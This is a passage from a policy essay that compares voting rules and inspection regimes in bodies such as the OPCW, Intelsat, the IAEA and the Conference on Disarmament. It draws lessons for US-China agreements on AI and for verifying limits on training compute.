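| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 |
| Western Europe and other states, including the US | 10 | 5 |
| Rotating between Asia and Latin America | 1 | None |

The United States and China can usually expect a seat under this rule, but they are not guaranteed one. Russia has one of the largest chemical industries in Eastern Europe, yet it was not on the 2024–25 council listed in OPCW's *Executive Council*, while Ukraine and Poland were. A rival power that joined an AI body under such a rule would have to accept that its neighbours might leave it out.

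Each council member has one vote, and a substantive decision needs two-thirds of all members, or 28 votes. Any 14 members can therefore block a decision, even by abstaining. Abstentions defeated the American motion against José Bustani in the council in 2002. It would have passed easily under a rule that counted only votes for and against.

A rule that counts abstentions as opposition could suit an AI body in which many members depend on both the United States and China. Those members could refuse to support one side without openly voting for the other. But the rule would also make it hard to act against a violator with powerful allies.

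The council has a different rule for challenge inspections, which a member can request when it suspects another of cheating. These go ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop them. That takes 31 votes, so any 11 members can ensure that an inspection goes ahead by not voting to stop it.

Reversing the question in this way would take away both powers' veto over inspections, even though the same high threshold gives them a veto over decisions. In the five-member example, suppose inspections went ahead unless 76 votes opposed them. China could not protect itself from inspection, even with the United States and India on its side. If China requested an inspection of an American laboratory, the other four members could not stop it, because they would have only 75 votes between them.

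The United States and China would each have to accept that the other could send inspectors whenever it liked, perhaps just to cause trouble. But the rule treats them equally, and it avoids the weakness of the MIRI draft, which apparently lets either founder block an inspection of itself.

Formal votes are fairly rare in these bodies. The OPCW says its council has generally been guided by consensus. When the full membership disagrees on a matter of substance, the convention requires the chairman to spend 24 hours seeking agreement before a vote. The voting rule still matters in these negotiations, because members have less reason to make concessions to a member they can outvote.

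### Intelsat, where the United States had most of the votes

Intelsat's founders were open about who was in charge. Congress had created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT) to set up a global system with other countries. COMSAT (1978) dates its formation to 1 February 1963 and describes itself as a privately owned corporation, but the president appointed three of its fifteen directors, which gave the government some influence over it.

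The August 1964 agreement based votes on each country's expected use of the satellites, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. They counted calls to distant American territories such as Guam, which raised the US share further. Forethought puts that share at 60.1 per cent.

The founders expected other countries to join and limited the newcomers' combined votes to 17 per cent. Every founder's share would shrink in proportion, but the American share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. (A starting share of 61 per cent, the figure in the CIA's *Intersputnik* (1972), fits this minimum slightly better, because 60.1 per cent would have shrunk to just under half.)

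The United States had more than half the votes, so it could pass ordinary decisions alone and block any decision. But for fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed another 12.5 percentage points. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points between them, so the United States had to win over at least one European government.

The Europeans could not use this to hold up the system forever. If members had not agreed within 60 days on certain practical matters, including the budget, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points. The United States could then go ahead with Canada, Australia and Japan. Members made most decisions unanimously, perhaps partly because everyone could predict the result of a vote.

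COMSAT managed the system as well as casting the American votes, and its role as manager may have mattered more than its share of the vote. It had ordered the first satellite before the 1964 agreement. Its staff knew far more about the technology than the other governments did, so those governments often had little choice but to rely on the advice of the company they were supposed to oversee.

European governments accepted these terms because they had no good alternative. They considered threatening to build their own system but realised they lacked the technology. They negotiated as a bloc and got a promise to renegotiate the terms later, when the Europeans expected to be stronger.

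Intelsat's permanent agreements, which took effect in February 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent however much the United States used the system. COMSAT lost its role as manager after a transition that lasted until 1979, and members got a procedure for setting up separate regional systems.

A 40 per cent share would still have been enough to block a decision that needed two-thirds of the votes. The new rules therefore let a proposal on a matter of substance also pass if all but three of the board's members supported it, whatever their share of the votes. The United States then needed at least three other members to be sure of blocking a proposal. An AI body could use a similar rule to stop one leader from vetoing a proposal that nearly every other member supports, though China would want to be sure that US allies could not use it to override a Chinese veto.

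Forethought argues that the United States was willing to give up later influence because it cared most about early decisions, such as which type of satellite to use. That bargain would be harder to repeat with AI. In 1964, both sides expected the American lead in satellites to shrink. But if the leading country in AI can use its models to build better ones, its lead may grow, and it would then have less reason to honour a promise to share control.

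### Why Moscow built its own system

The Soviet Union could have joined Intelsat in 1964, but the CIA estimated that it would have received about 0.5 per cent of the votes. Although it was a superpower and had launched the first satellite, it made few international calls, and most of its long-distance communications were within its own borders. The voting formula made sense for sharing the costs of a telephone system, but it gave Moscow almost no say in a service it had little need for.

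The Soviet government objected most strongly to the votes. It also disliked the goal of a single global system, which seemed to leave no room for its own satellites, and the rule that members had to belong to the International Telecommunication Union. That rule kept out East Germany, North Vietnam, North Korea and the People's Republic of China.

Moscow's alternative was Intersputnik. Soviet officials presented a draft to eight friendly governments in 1967 and took it to a UN conference in Vienna in August 1968, where they promoted the principle of one vote per country. Almost immediately afterwards, the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia, one of the draft's co-sponsors. The members signed the final agreement in November 1971.

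Intersputnik was much less equal in practice than its voting rule suggested. Its headquarters were in Moscow, and only the Soviet Union had the satellites and rockets the organization needed. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the INTERSPUTNIK*, in JAXA's text, let members use Soviet satellite channels free of charge until the end of 1973. The CIA expected Moscow to make all the major decisions, whatever the formal rule. Intersputnik's example is a good reason to look beyond WAICO's promise of sovereign equality and ask who will supply its models and computing power.

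Intersputnik was also a commercial failure compared with Intelsat. In May 1972 it had nine members, all communist, and was still testing a prototype satellite, while Intelsat had 83 members and seven working satellites. So a rival power's absence did Intelsat little harm, as one would expect of a club good.

China joined Intelsat on 16 August 1977, according to the entry for the *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. On joining, it declared the earlier signatures by Taiwan's government "illegal and null and void". By then the United States no longer had a majority of the votes and COMSAT was being phased out as manager. These changes may have made membership easier for Beijing to accept, but the People's Republic had also replaced Taiwan in UN agencies and was on much better terms with Washington.

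The Soviet Union took longer to join. It first became a customer, agreeing in 1971 to build an earth station that used Intelsat satellites for the emergency hotline with Washington, on terms that let it avoid formal dealings with the organisation. In March 1985 the two sides were discussing a memorandum of understanding, but an Intelsat official said there was "no talk about membership", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Soviets will not join Intelsat at the present* (1985). Moscow joined in May 1991, seven months before the Soviet Union dissolved.

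Intelsat's experience suggests that a rival can use a US-led body for decades without joining it. For AI standards or incident reports, such use may be nearly as good as membership. But founders who want the rival as a member should not base votes on something it has very little of. China would do much better under a formula based on AI than the Soviet Union did under one based on telephone calls, though the choice between counting chips, spending, users or population could easily change China's share of the votes by ten percentage points or more.

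### The votes in "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's plan for an international project to build AGI borrows heavily from Intelsat, but it bases votes on ownership instead of use. It divides the project's equity as follows.

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Reserved for all states in good standing | 10% |
| For sale to other states, companies and individuals | 23% |

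Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. These include when to release a model, which company builds it, what values it should follow, and whether a country is in good standing. Forethought's summary says that at least two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) must also agree, but its draft treaty omits this condition.

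If all equity carried votes, and China somehow held the whole reserve and all of the 23 per cent for sale, it would have 33 per cent of the votes. That would still fall short of the just over 33.3 per cent needed to block a two-thirds decision.

Even that is more than China could get, because all the states in good standing share the reserve, half of it equally and half by population. If nearly every country qualified, China would receive about 0.9 per cent, for a total of roughly 24 per cent. The founders together have 67 per cent, so they could pass any major decision even if the rest of the world objected.

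China's votes would still give it some influence. If all the non-founders opposed a major decision, the United States would need almost all of the other founders' 15 points, so a single reluctant ally could probably stop it. The United States might then turn to China, whose 24 per cent, added to its own 52, would easily exceed two-thirds. China would therefore have most influence when the United States and its allies disagreed. The condition that six founders must agree would largely prevent such deals, but the draft treaty does not include it.

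The rule that companies can own equity but not vote creates another problem. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and Forethought counted only voting equity, the American share would rise to 52 out of 77, or 67.5 per cent. The United States would then have enough votes to make major decisions alone, and only the requirement for founders' agreement would check it.

Forethought justifies its plan mostly by what Washington would accept. It gives the United States a majority because the most likely alternative is an American project with no foreign votes. The two-thirds rule is meant to limit American power over the most important decisions. Selling equity in stages would help pay for a series of larger training runs, and the reserve would give countries outside the project a reason not to steal its models or race against it. Forethought also wants a coalition of democracies in control,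 partly because it thinks authoritarian governments would be less likely to compromise. It presents the plan as a work in progress and expects many details to be wrong.

By joining, China would gain the right to buy frontier chips, profits in proportion to its investment, and a seat on the board if it held more than 1 per cent of the investment. But outsiders in good standing already get some profits, access to models, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. The main benefits of membership would be the chips and the larger profits, because China's votes would seldom decide anything.

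China would have to give up a lot in return. Members could not train a model using more than 10²⁷ operations without the project's approval. Approving a training run is not on the list of major decisions, so it would apparently need only a simple majority, which would let Washington refuse every Chinese request by itself. If China left the project and kept to the limit on its own, the founders could still declare it no longer in good standing without its consent.

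The plan's other protections against American domination would not help China either. The leaders of every founding state would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use the models unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. China would have neither a switch nor a part of the models.

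Changing the percentages a little would not solve this. The threshold for major decisions would have to rise to about 77 per cent for China, with 24 per cent, to block them alone. Beijing could then stop the United States from releasing models that American companies had built and American taxpayers had largely paid for, and Congress would be very unlikely to agree to that. A more promising change would be to move the limit on training runs from the project to a separate agreement, with a voting threshold high enough for either country to block any change. The United States could keep its majority in the project, and China would not need permission from an American-controlled board to train its own models.

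## What a rival will let inspectors see

A voting rule can decide whether an inspection goes ahead, but only among governments that have already agreed to admit inspectors. Rivals are unlikely to limit their own AI unless they can check on each other. Asked about pausing dangerous development, US Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause too, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026). But an inspector who can confirm that a data centre is not training a forbidden model may also learn its owner's secrets.

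The United States met this difficulty while negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). In 1984 Vice President George H. W. Bush presented a draft treaty in Geneva that included inspections on demand. Moscow had long resisted foreign inspectors, so the proposal seemed unlikely to bring any to American sites. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted the principle of inspections on demand. American officials began to worry about what Soviet inspectors might see at American military and industrial sites, and by 1991 the United States was asking for weaker inspections.

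### From self-reporting to inspection on demand

Arms-control agreements have asked for very different amounts of openness.

| What the state accepts | Example | What it can still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting on itself | Biological Weapons Convention | Anything it leaves out |
| Visits to sites it chooses | IAEA agreements with nuclear-armed states | Every site it leaves off the list |
| Routine visits to declared sites | OPCW visits to chemical plants | Sites it fails to declare |
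| Inspection on demand, anywhere | CWC | Unrelated secrets, and whatever it can move in time |

The largest step is from routine visits to on-demand inspections, because only on-demand inspections give access to places that a state has not declared.

Inspectors can also stay at a site permanently. Under the START I treaty, American and Russian inspectors could watch certain facilities around the clock and check every vehicle large enough to carry a missile or other item limited by the treaty, as Wasil and colleagues describe. This was intrusive, but counting large objects at a factory gate reveals little about how they work. The MIRI draft treaty would give inspectors continuing physical access to AI chips, at least at first. Scher and colleagues accept that verifying the treaty could leak sensitive information.

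### Why the IAEA asks so little of nuclear-armed states

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five recognised nuclear powers to admit inspectors. In 1967 the United States offered to open its civilian plants anyway, because other industrial countries complained that inspections would burden their nuclear companies but not American ones. According to the US nuclear regulator's account, *U.S-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, the Senate unanimously approved the resulting agreement in 1980.

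The other four powers also made voluntary offers. China was the last, and its 1985 announcement surprised delegates at the IAEA's annual conference, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*.

China's agreement took effect in September 1989, and the IAEA's *Accord du 20 septembre 1988 entre la République populaire de Chine* (1989) gives its terms. China sends the agency a list of civilian sites, and the agency chooses which to inspect. China must approve each inspector. It can add or remove sites as it sees fit, and it can withdraw nuclear material from an inspected site by notifying the agency, which ends safeguards on that material. China can keep its most sensitive design documents in the country and have the agency examine them there. Either side can end the agreement with six months' notice if it decides that the agreement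 no longer serves its purpose.

By 2004 China had submitted nine facilities for IAEA safeguards. In 2024 only two Chinese sites were under safeguards, a power reactor and an enrichment plant, according to Hiroshima Prefecture's yearly survey of nuclear policy (2026). The United States had one, a storage site, although it has made nearly all its civilian facilities eligible. The figures were the same in 2022, according to Hiroshima for Peace. Offering more facilities therefore hardly increases inspection, because the IAEA prefers to spend its money in countries where it might find a secret bomb programme.

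Other governments still press for more inspections in the nuclear-armed states, mainly on grounds of fairness. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) reports that one member of the IAEA's board asked in 2013 for wider offers that covered enrichment and reprocessing plants. All five powers have also signed additional protocols, which can give inspectors access to more places. Hiroshima Prefecture notes that the American protocol has access provisions like those for states without nuclear weapons. The British and French protocols have more limited provisions, and the Chinese and Russian ones have none.

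These terms kept the strongest states inside the system because the IAEA was not trying to limit their arsenals. Its inspectors in China check only that material stays at the listed sites unless China withdraws it properly. An AI body that limited frontier development would need to check the United States and China above all, so the same terms would be nearly useless. China or an American company could list an ageing data centre, train its largest model elsewhere, and withdraw the listed site whenever it needed the chips.

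Voluntary offers would be more useful as a trial. Each government could open one data centre, test the inspection equipment, and find out which secrets leaked. But the IAEA's arrangement did not oblige governments to add to their lists of sites open to inspection, and 35 years after China's agreement took effect inspectors were still checking only two sites. An AI agreement that began this way would need a deadline for listing every data centre above a certain size.

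### Inspection on demand in the chemical convention

Any member of the CWC can request a challenge inspection at any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the other member has no right to refuse. The OPCW's council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members decide within twelve hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision.

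The accused state gets at least twelve hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country. It must take them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival and let them in within 108 hours. It could therefore have five days to clean up, though traces of some chemicals last much longer.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, "managed access" protects secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. The site's staff can shroud equipment, log off computers and remove papers. They can limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present, or have inspectors choose only a sample of rooms to enter. If the staff refuse access to something, the state must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying. In an AI data centre, inspectors might count the chips and trace the cables with the screens off.

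No member has ever requested a challenge inspection, even though the United States has accused Russia for years of keeping an undeclared chemical weapons programme. Good behaviour therefore cannot be the only reason for the lack of requests. Supporters of the rule say the lack of requests shows that it deters cheating, because a state cannot be sure that any hiding place is safe, and this is hard to disprove.

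Several things probably explain why no state has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The accused state might demand an inspection in return. A search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser, as the search of the Chinese ship *Yinhe* embarrassed Washington, and naming the right building could reveal an intelligence source. Governments can also take milder steps, such as asking for clarification or, as in Syria, relying on the OPCW's fact-finding missions. These reasons seem to explain the lack of requests better than deterrence alone. They also suggest that deterrence is weakening, since a right that nobody uses becomes harder to use.

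The United States has also given other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention reason to doubt that it would accept every inspection. Its 1998 law implementing the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention has no such exception.

An AI agreement might avoid some of this by giving each side a yearly quota of inspections that require no accusation. New START allowed up to 18 a year, and the United States and Russia used them routinely until the pandemic. A quota inspection is less insulting than a challenge inspection, and neither side is embarrassed if it finds nothing. But New START's inspectors could visit only declared bases and facilities, so an AI agreement with a quota would still need a separate rule for suspected hidden sites.

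### The treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, relies on yearly reports from its members instead of inspectors, and many members do not send them. The Soviet Union, which had helped negotiate the convention, hid part of its secret weapons programme in supposedly civilian institutes. Defectors began exposing the programme in 1989.

In 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to exchange visits. Western experts went to Russian laboratories, and Russian experts visited the drug company Pfizer's plants in the United States. The process broke down within a few years, before anyone had inspected a military laboratory. The Russians had insisted on equal access, which for the United States meant opening private companies that had no part in a weapons programme.

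In July 2001, after more than six years of negotiation, the United States rejected a protocol that would have added compulsory declarations and visits. American officials argued that it would not catch a determined cheat but would put biodefence work and company secrets at risk. Wasil and colleagues also mention the risk to company secrets. That September, American newspapers revealed secret biodefence projects that would have been awkward to explain to foreign inspectors, so Washington may have had more to protect than it admitted. But the objection that the protocol would miss a determined cheat was serious, because a weapons laboratory can be small, uses much the same equipment as a vaccine laboratory, and can regrow a destroyed culture from a tiny sample.

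AI has features of both chemical and biological weapons. The data centre for a large training run is at least as conspicuous as a chemical plant. The finished model is more like a bacterial culture, because anyone who keeps a copy can start again.

### What outsiders can see of AI

Large data centres are fairly easy to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites reliably detect those that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A site of that size has cooling towers or large chiller plants, which look odd on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooler as a hospital, and 100 chips fit inside a shipping container. In one test, software examining satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

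Whether this is good enough depends on the limit members choose. By Scher and colleagues' estimates of chip speed, 10,000 H100s would pass MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ operations in little more than a day but would need about three years to reach 10²⁷, the limit in Forethought's plan. Satellites could therefore help enforce a high limit but not a low one. Even that assumes nobody is trying to conceal a site. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a government could hide 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

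Sales records provide some of the missing information. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but it has located only about 15 per cent in specific buildings. New chips are easier to follow because so few companies can make them. An agreement with China would also have to cover Chinese chip factories, and outsiders would need Beijing's help to count their output.

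*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and what for. All of these checks could be in place in about a year. One way to check location is to time a chip's replies to servers at known places. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that this would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

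The obstacle to location checks is political, because they could also help Washington enforce its export controls. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and shut-off functions in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Beijing would probably accept location checks only if it helped design them and the results went to someone other than the US Commerce Department.

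### What needs access

Satellites and sales records show where chips are, but not whether they are training a new model or answering users' questions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the remaining work into checking that declared activities are what the developer says, that known data centres do nothing else, and that nobody has a hidden data centre.

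A check on a declared training run might go as follows. The developer saves copies of the model at intervals, along with a record of the data it used. Inspectors choose a stretch between two copies and repeat it on a small group of computers that both sides have secured. If the result matches, that part of the declaration is probably true. Sensors in the data centre then estimate the total amount of computing, to confirm that the declared work accounts for all of it.

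The inspectors' computers could stay in the developer's country, so the model would never leave it. China's 1988 agreement with the IAEA has a similar rule for sensitive design documents. But somebody would have to build computers that both governments trusted, and the developer might prepare false data that would pass the repeat run. Baker and colleagues list both problems as unsolved.

Nuclear inspectors have sometimes answered a narrow question without seeing anything else. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they distinguished types of missile by measuring their neutron emissions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful behaviour in advance. That is a fair criticism of attempts to verify that a model is safe, but verifying how much computing someone has done is easier,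 and physical measurements may help.

Research on such measurements is at an early stage. Ansari reports that software has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current in an Nvidia H200, and a related set of recordings includes training hidden inside declared work for users. Hidden training is the right kind of test, but a treaty would need the method to work across tens of thousands of chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* offers only a schematic design for a device that would record the data moving through a group of chips for later checking.

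| Method | What it could show | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large data centres | In use |
| Sales and ownership records | Who owns most chips | In use, with large gaps |
| Visits by inspectors | How many chips a site has | Ready, given permission |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects | Ready, but of uncertain value |
| Location checks | Whether a chip has moved | About a year away |
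| Power and current sensors | Whether chips are training a model | Tested, but not against determined cheats |
| Repeating part of a training run | Whether a declaration is true | Research, with no proven treaty version |
| Recording traffic between chips | Whether a site did undeclared work | Design only |
| Counters built into chips | Total computing done | Years away |

The built-in counters are furthest from use. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that chips containing them would take another four years to become common enough. The United States and China would also have to trust each other's chip designers or agree on a third party's design.

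Whistleblowers and interviews need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues think they could provide some assurance soon. They would probably work less well in China, where an engineer who told a foreign body about a secret state project could go to prison for espionage. A treaty could promise protection, but this would help only if Chinese engineers believed the promise.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that verifying many agreements is likely feasible, even at short notice, with enough political will and some help from the countries being monitored. That seems right for an agreement with a high limit and inspectors inside the largest data centres, but too optimistic for a low limit or for any rule about who holds a copy of a model.

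Inspection also carries a danger that technology cannot remove, because a register of data centres would serve as a list of targets. MIRI's draft permits sabotage and strikes on AI hardware as a last resort. Hiroshima Prefecture reports that after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA and demanded guarantees for the safety of its facilities and scientists. Beijing would probably want a promise that nobody would attack its declared sites, like the one India and Pakistan have had for their nuclear facilities since 1988.

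### What American and Chinese experts have discussed

Neither the US nor the Chinese government appears to have said publicly how much inspection of its AI it would accept. Their incident channel involves only self-reporting. Officials from the two countries held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, written for the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, Camp and Bachman (2025) call the outcomes of the official talks modest and want more technical experts in the unofficial ones.

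Scientists have gone further than officials. In September 2024 a group that included leading American and Chinese researchers met in Venice for the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They called for methods that might eventually let states check one another's safety measures and declarations of large training runs, including independent audits, software records and mechanisms built into chips. The proposal comes closest to routine checks on declared activity. The group did not propose inspection on demand, and its members did not speak for their governments.

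The Venice group also wanted countries to develop and test verification methods together. Each side could then check whether the equipment could be fooled or would reveal secrets before having to rely on it.

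## How bodies with rival powers stall or split

Rivals that agree to inspections can later shut the inspectors out, and many never reach an agreement. Arms control in space had a quick success in 1967, when the United States and the Soviet Union banned nuclear weapons from orbit, but the leading powers have since agreed on very little else about weapons there.

### A treaty with no organisation to run

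The Outer Space Treaty forbids its members to put nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the Moon. It also forbids military bases and weapons tests on the Moon. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted separate drafts on the same day in June 1966 and agreed on a common text by December.

The United States and the Soviet Union had failed to agree for much of the previous decade. The U.S. State Department's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* traces the talks back to 1957, when the United States proposed international checks on the testing of space objects. The Soviet Union, which was about to launch the first satellite, refused. From 1960 to 1962 it would agree to keep space peaceful only if the United States also gave up the foreign bases where it kept shorter-range missiles. Western governments replied that this would upset the military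 balance. In September 1963, about six weeks after signing the partial ban on nuclear tests, Moscow dropped the condition. The next month, the General Assembly unanimously passed a resolution against nuclear weapons in orbit, and the treaty later made the ban binding.

Neither side lost much by accepting the ban. A bomb in orbit passes over its target only briefly and is harder to control than a missile in a silo, so neither government had much use for one. By January 1967 only the Soviet Union, the United States and France had launched satellites on their own rockets, so few states had anything to give up. The United States could also do without inspectors, because it judged its tracking systems good enough to detect launches and objects in orbit. Those systems could not show what a satellite was carrying, but that mattered less then than it does now.

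The treaty created no board, budget or director, so the two powers had no reason to quarrel over who would lead. Members consult one another directly, and an amendment binds only the states that accept it. China joined in December 1983 without having helped to write the treaty, and it did not have to admit inspectors to its launch sites.

A narrow ban encourages governments to build whatever falls just outside it. In November 1967, a month after the Outer Space Treaty's ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit took effect, the United States revealed that the Soviet Union was testing a missile that would put a warhead into low orbit and bring it down before it had circled the Earth once. According to The Space Review, President Lyndon Johnson's administration said publicly that the system did not violate the treaty. The treaty survived partly because the United States chose to interpret it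 generously. A limit on AI training runs would raise similar questions about runs just below the threshold.

### Why the next space treaty failed

In February 2008 Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, presented a Russian-Chinese draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament. It would have banned all weapons in space and the threat or use of force against satellites. The American ambassador replied with a long list of objections in *Letter dated 19 August 2008 from the Permanent Representative* (Rocca, 2008). Six years later the Russian and Chinese ambassadors submitted a revised draft that met some of those objections in *Letter dated 10 June 2014 from the Permanent Representative* (Borodavkin and Wu, 2014).

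| Subject of the US objection | 2008 draft | 2014 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Left to a possible later protocol | Left to a possible later protocol |
| Anti-satellite weapons on the ground | States may build and deploy them | States may build and deploy them |
| Meaning of "threat of force" | The threat of any "hostile" action | A clear statement of intent to cause damage |
| Enforcement | A new body takes unspecified "steps" to end a violation | The body can find a violation, recommend remedies and refer the dispute to the UN |
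| Amendments | Simple majority | Consensus |

The revision dealt with the last three objections fairly well but did not address the first two, which were the most serious. In January 2007 China had destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a ground-launched missile. Rocca pointed out that the draft would probably have allowed that test, while banning the space-based missile defences that the United States might want. A state could also build and store space weapons on the ground, then deploy them soon after leaving the treaty.

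Definitions were difficult for the more basic reason that a satellite able to approach and repair another can also disable it. A rule based on equipment would therefore cover harmless satellites, and one based on intentions would be hard to check. AI poses the same problem, since a model that finds flaws in software can help people fix or exploit them.

But better wording might not have won American support. According to Rocca's paper, the United States had opposed agreements limiting its military use of space for thirty years, and had considered a ban on such weapons impossible to verify for almost as long. It would not even support a committee to negotiate the treaty. In September 2014 another American ambassador, Robert Wood, called the new draft "fundamentally flawed" and recommended voluntary measures instead, as Jeff Foust reported for SpaceNews. Wood said the United States would consider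 a fair and verifiable proposal but had not yet seen one.

Rocca also objected to leaving a treaty's essential provisions to later negotiations. On this view, the founders of an AI body could decide later where to put its headquarters, but they would have to agree on inspection at the start.

### The vote on nuclear weapons in orbit

In February 2024 American officials told reporters that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites from orbit. President Vladimir Putin denied any plan to put nuclear weapons in space. The United States and Japan then asked the UN Security Council to reaffirm the 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit and to call on states not to develop nuclear weapons designed to be placed there. Sixty-five countries sponsored the draft resolution.

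Before the vote on 24 April, Russia and China proposed an amendment calling for a ban on all weapons in space. It received seven votes in favour and seven against, with Switzerland abstaining, two short of the nine it needed. The record of the UN Security Council's *9616th meeting* (2024) shows that the original text then won 13 votes, but Russia vetoed it and China abstained.

Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, compared banning only weapons of mass destruction to putting a roof on a house before building the walls. He had a point, since the 1967 treaty leaves other weapons in orbit legal. But as the American ambassador noted, Russia would have given up nothing by accepting the resolution if it meant to keep the existing ban. Russia's position resembled the Soviet one of 1960 to 1962, when Moscow refused to settle the question of space separately from that of American bases.

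China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said China agreed with the resolution's statements about the 1967 treaty but that the resolution covered only one aspect of the subject. He also preferred to discuss space in bodies open to more states, such as the Conference on Disarmament. The Americans accused China of protecting Russia, although China did not join the veto. On 20 May Russia put forward its own text, which included the failed amendment. The members split exactly as they had before, according to the United Nations' *For Second Time Since Late April Security Council Fails to Adopt First-Ever*, so each side had now blocked the other's version of a ban that both claimed to want.

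### How the Conference on Disarmament got stuck

The forum that Fu recommended has not produced a treaty text since 1996, when it negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. It could not adopt even that text because India objected, so Australia took the treaty to the General Assembly, which approved it by 158 votes to 3. In September 2014 an Egyptian delegate complained of an 18-year stalemate, according to UN Geneva (2014).

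The Conference's rules make it easy to prevent work from starting. Its 65 members must agree by consensus on a programme of work before they can negotiate anything, and the programme lapses at the end of each year. A government can block a subject it dislikes without arguing against it, by insisting that a second subject get equal treatment, knowing that another member will refuse.

A package put to the members in 2007 shows how this happens. According to UN Geneva (2008), the Conference would have negotiated a ban on producing fissile material (the plutonium and highly enriched uranium used in bombs), but only discussed nuclear disarmament, weapons in space and promises not to attack states that have no nuclear weapons. Governments that cared most about one of those three subjects were being asked to accept discussion while others got treaty negotiations. The members did not agree, and the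 Conference did no substantive work that year.

China had made this kind of demand a few years earlier. In August 1998, after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons, the Conference set up a committee to negotiate the ban on fissile material. The committee met for a few weeks and lapsed at the end of the session. From 1999 China would not agree to revive it unless the Conference also negotiated on space, which the United States refused to do.

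China's reasons were sensible enough. Washington was planning a national missile defence, parts of which might one day be in space. China had only a small number of missiles that could reach the United States, and a working defence might have stopped any that survived an American first strike. China would then have needed more warheads, and therefore more plutonium or uranium. Sceptics could reply that the link also let Beijing keep the option of producing more material without openly opposing the ban, and both explanations may be true.

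In August 2003 China gave way and accepted discussions on space with no commitment to negotiate, but this made little difference. The following July the United States announced that it no longer thought the ban on fissile material could be effectively verified, which reopened a question most members had considered settled. When the Conference finally agreed on a programme in May 2009, Pakistan kept the negotiations from starting because it had less material than India and did not want a ban to make that gap permanent.

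Removing one obstacle did not end the deadlock, because the rule let every other member create another. Linking subjects works better when two governments are negotiating a single bargain, such as limits on AI in return for chips, than when 65 governments can each add a condition.

Members of a deadlocked body can also act elsewhere. Canada led negotiations outside the Conference to ban anti-personnel mines, and states signed the treaty in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Wasil and colleagues describe governments imposing export controls outside the Wassenaar Arrangement after Russia obstructed updates to the Arrangement's lists. This is a good way to get rules among partners, but it does not help when the rules are supposed to limit a rival's conduct.

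### Outvoting Russia at the OPCW

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had the opposite problem, because its members could act over the objection of a great power. Until late 2017, a joint UN-OPCW investigation identified those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia, the Syrian government's ally, then vetoed the investigation's renewal in the Security Council. Britain and eleven other countries responded by asking for a special session of the OPCW's members (Sanders-Zakre 2018, *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*).

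On 27 June 2018 the members voted by 82 to 24, with 26 abstentions, to let the OPCW name the perpetrators itself. The 82 were well over two-thirds of the votes cast but only about 42 per cent of the membership. The roll call in McLeish's *Chemical weapons* shows China, India, South Africa and Vietnam voting with Russia. Russia argued that only the Security Council could assign blame, and Iran argued that the convention gave the OPCW no such power. Supporters believed the convention already gave it that power, while opponents thought the members would have to amend the treaty first.

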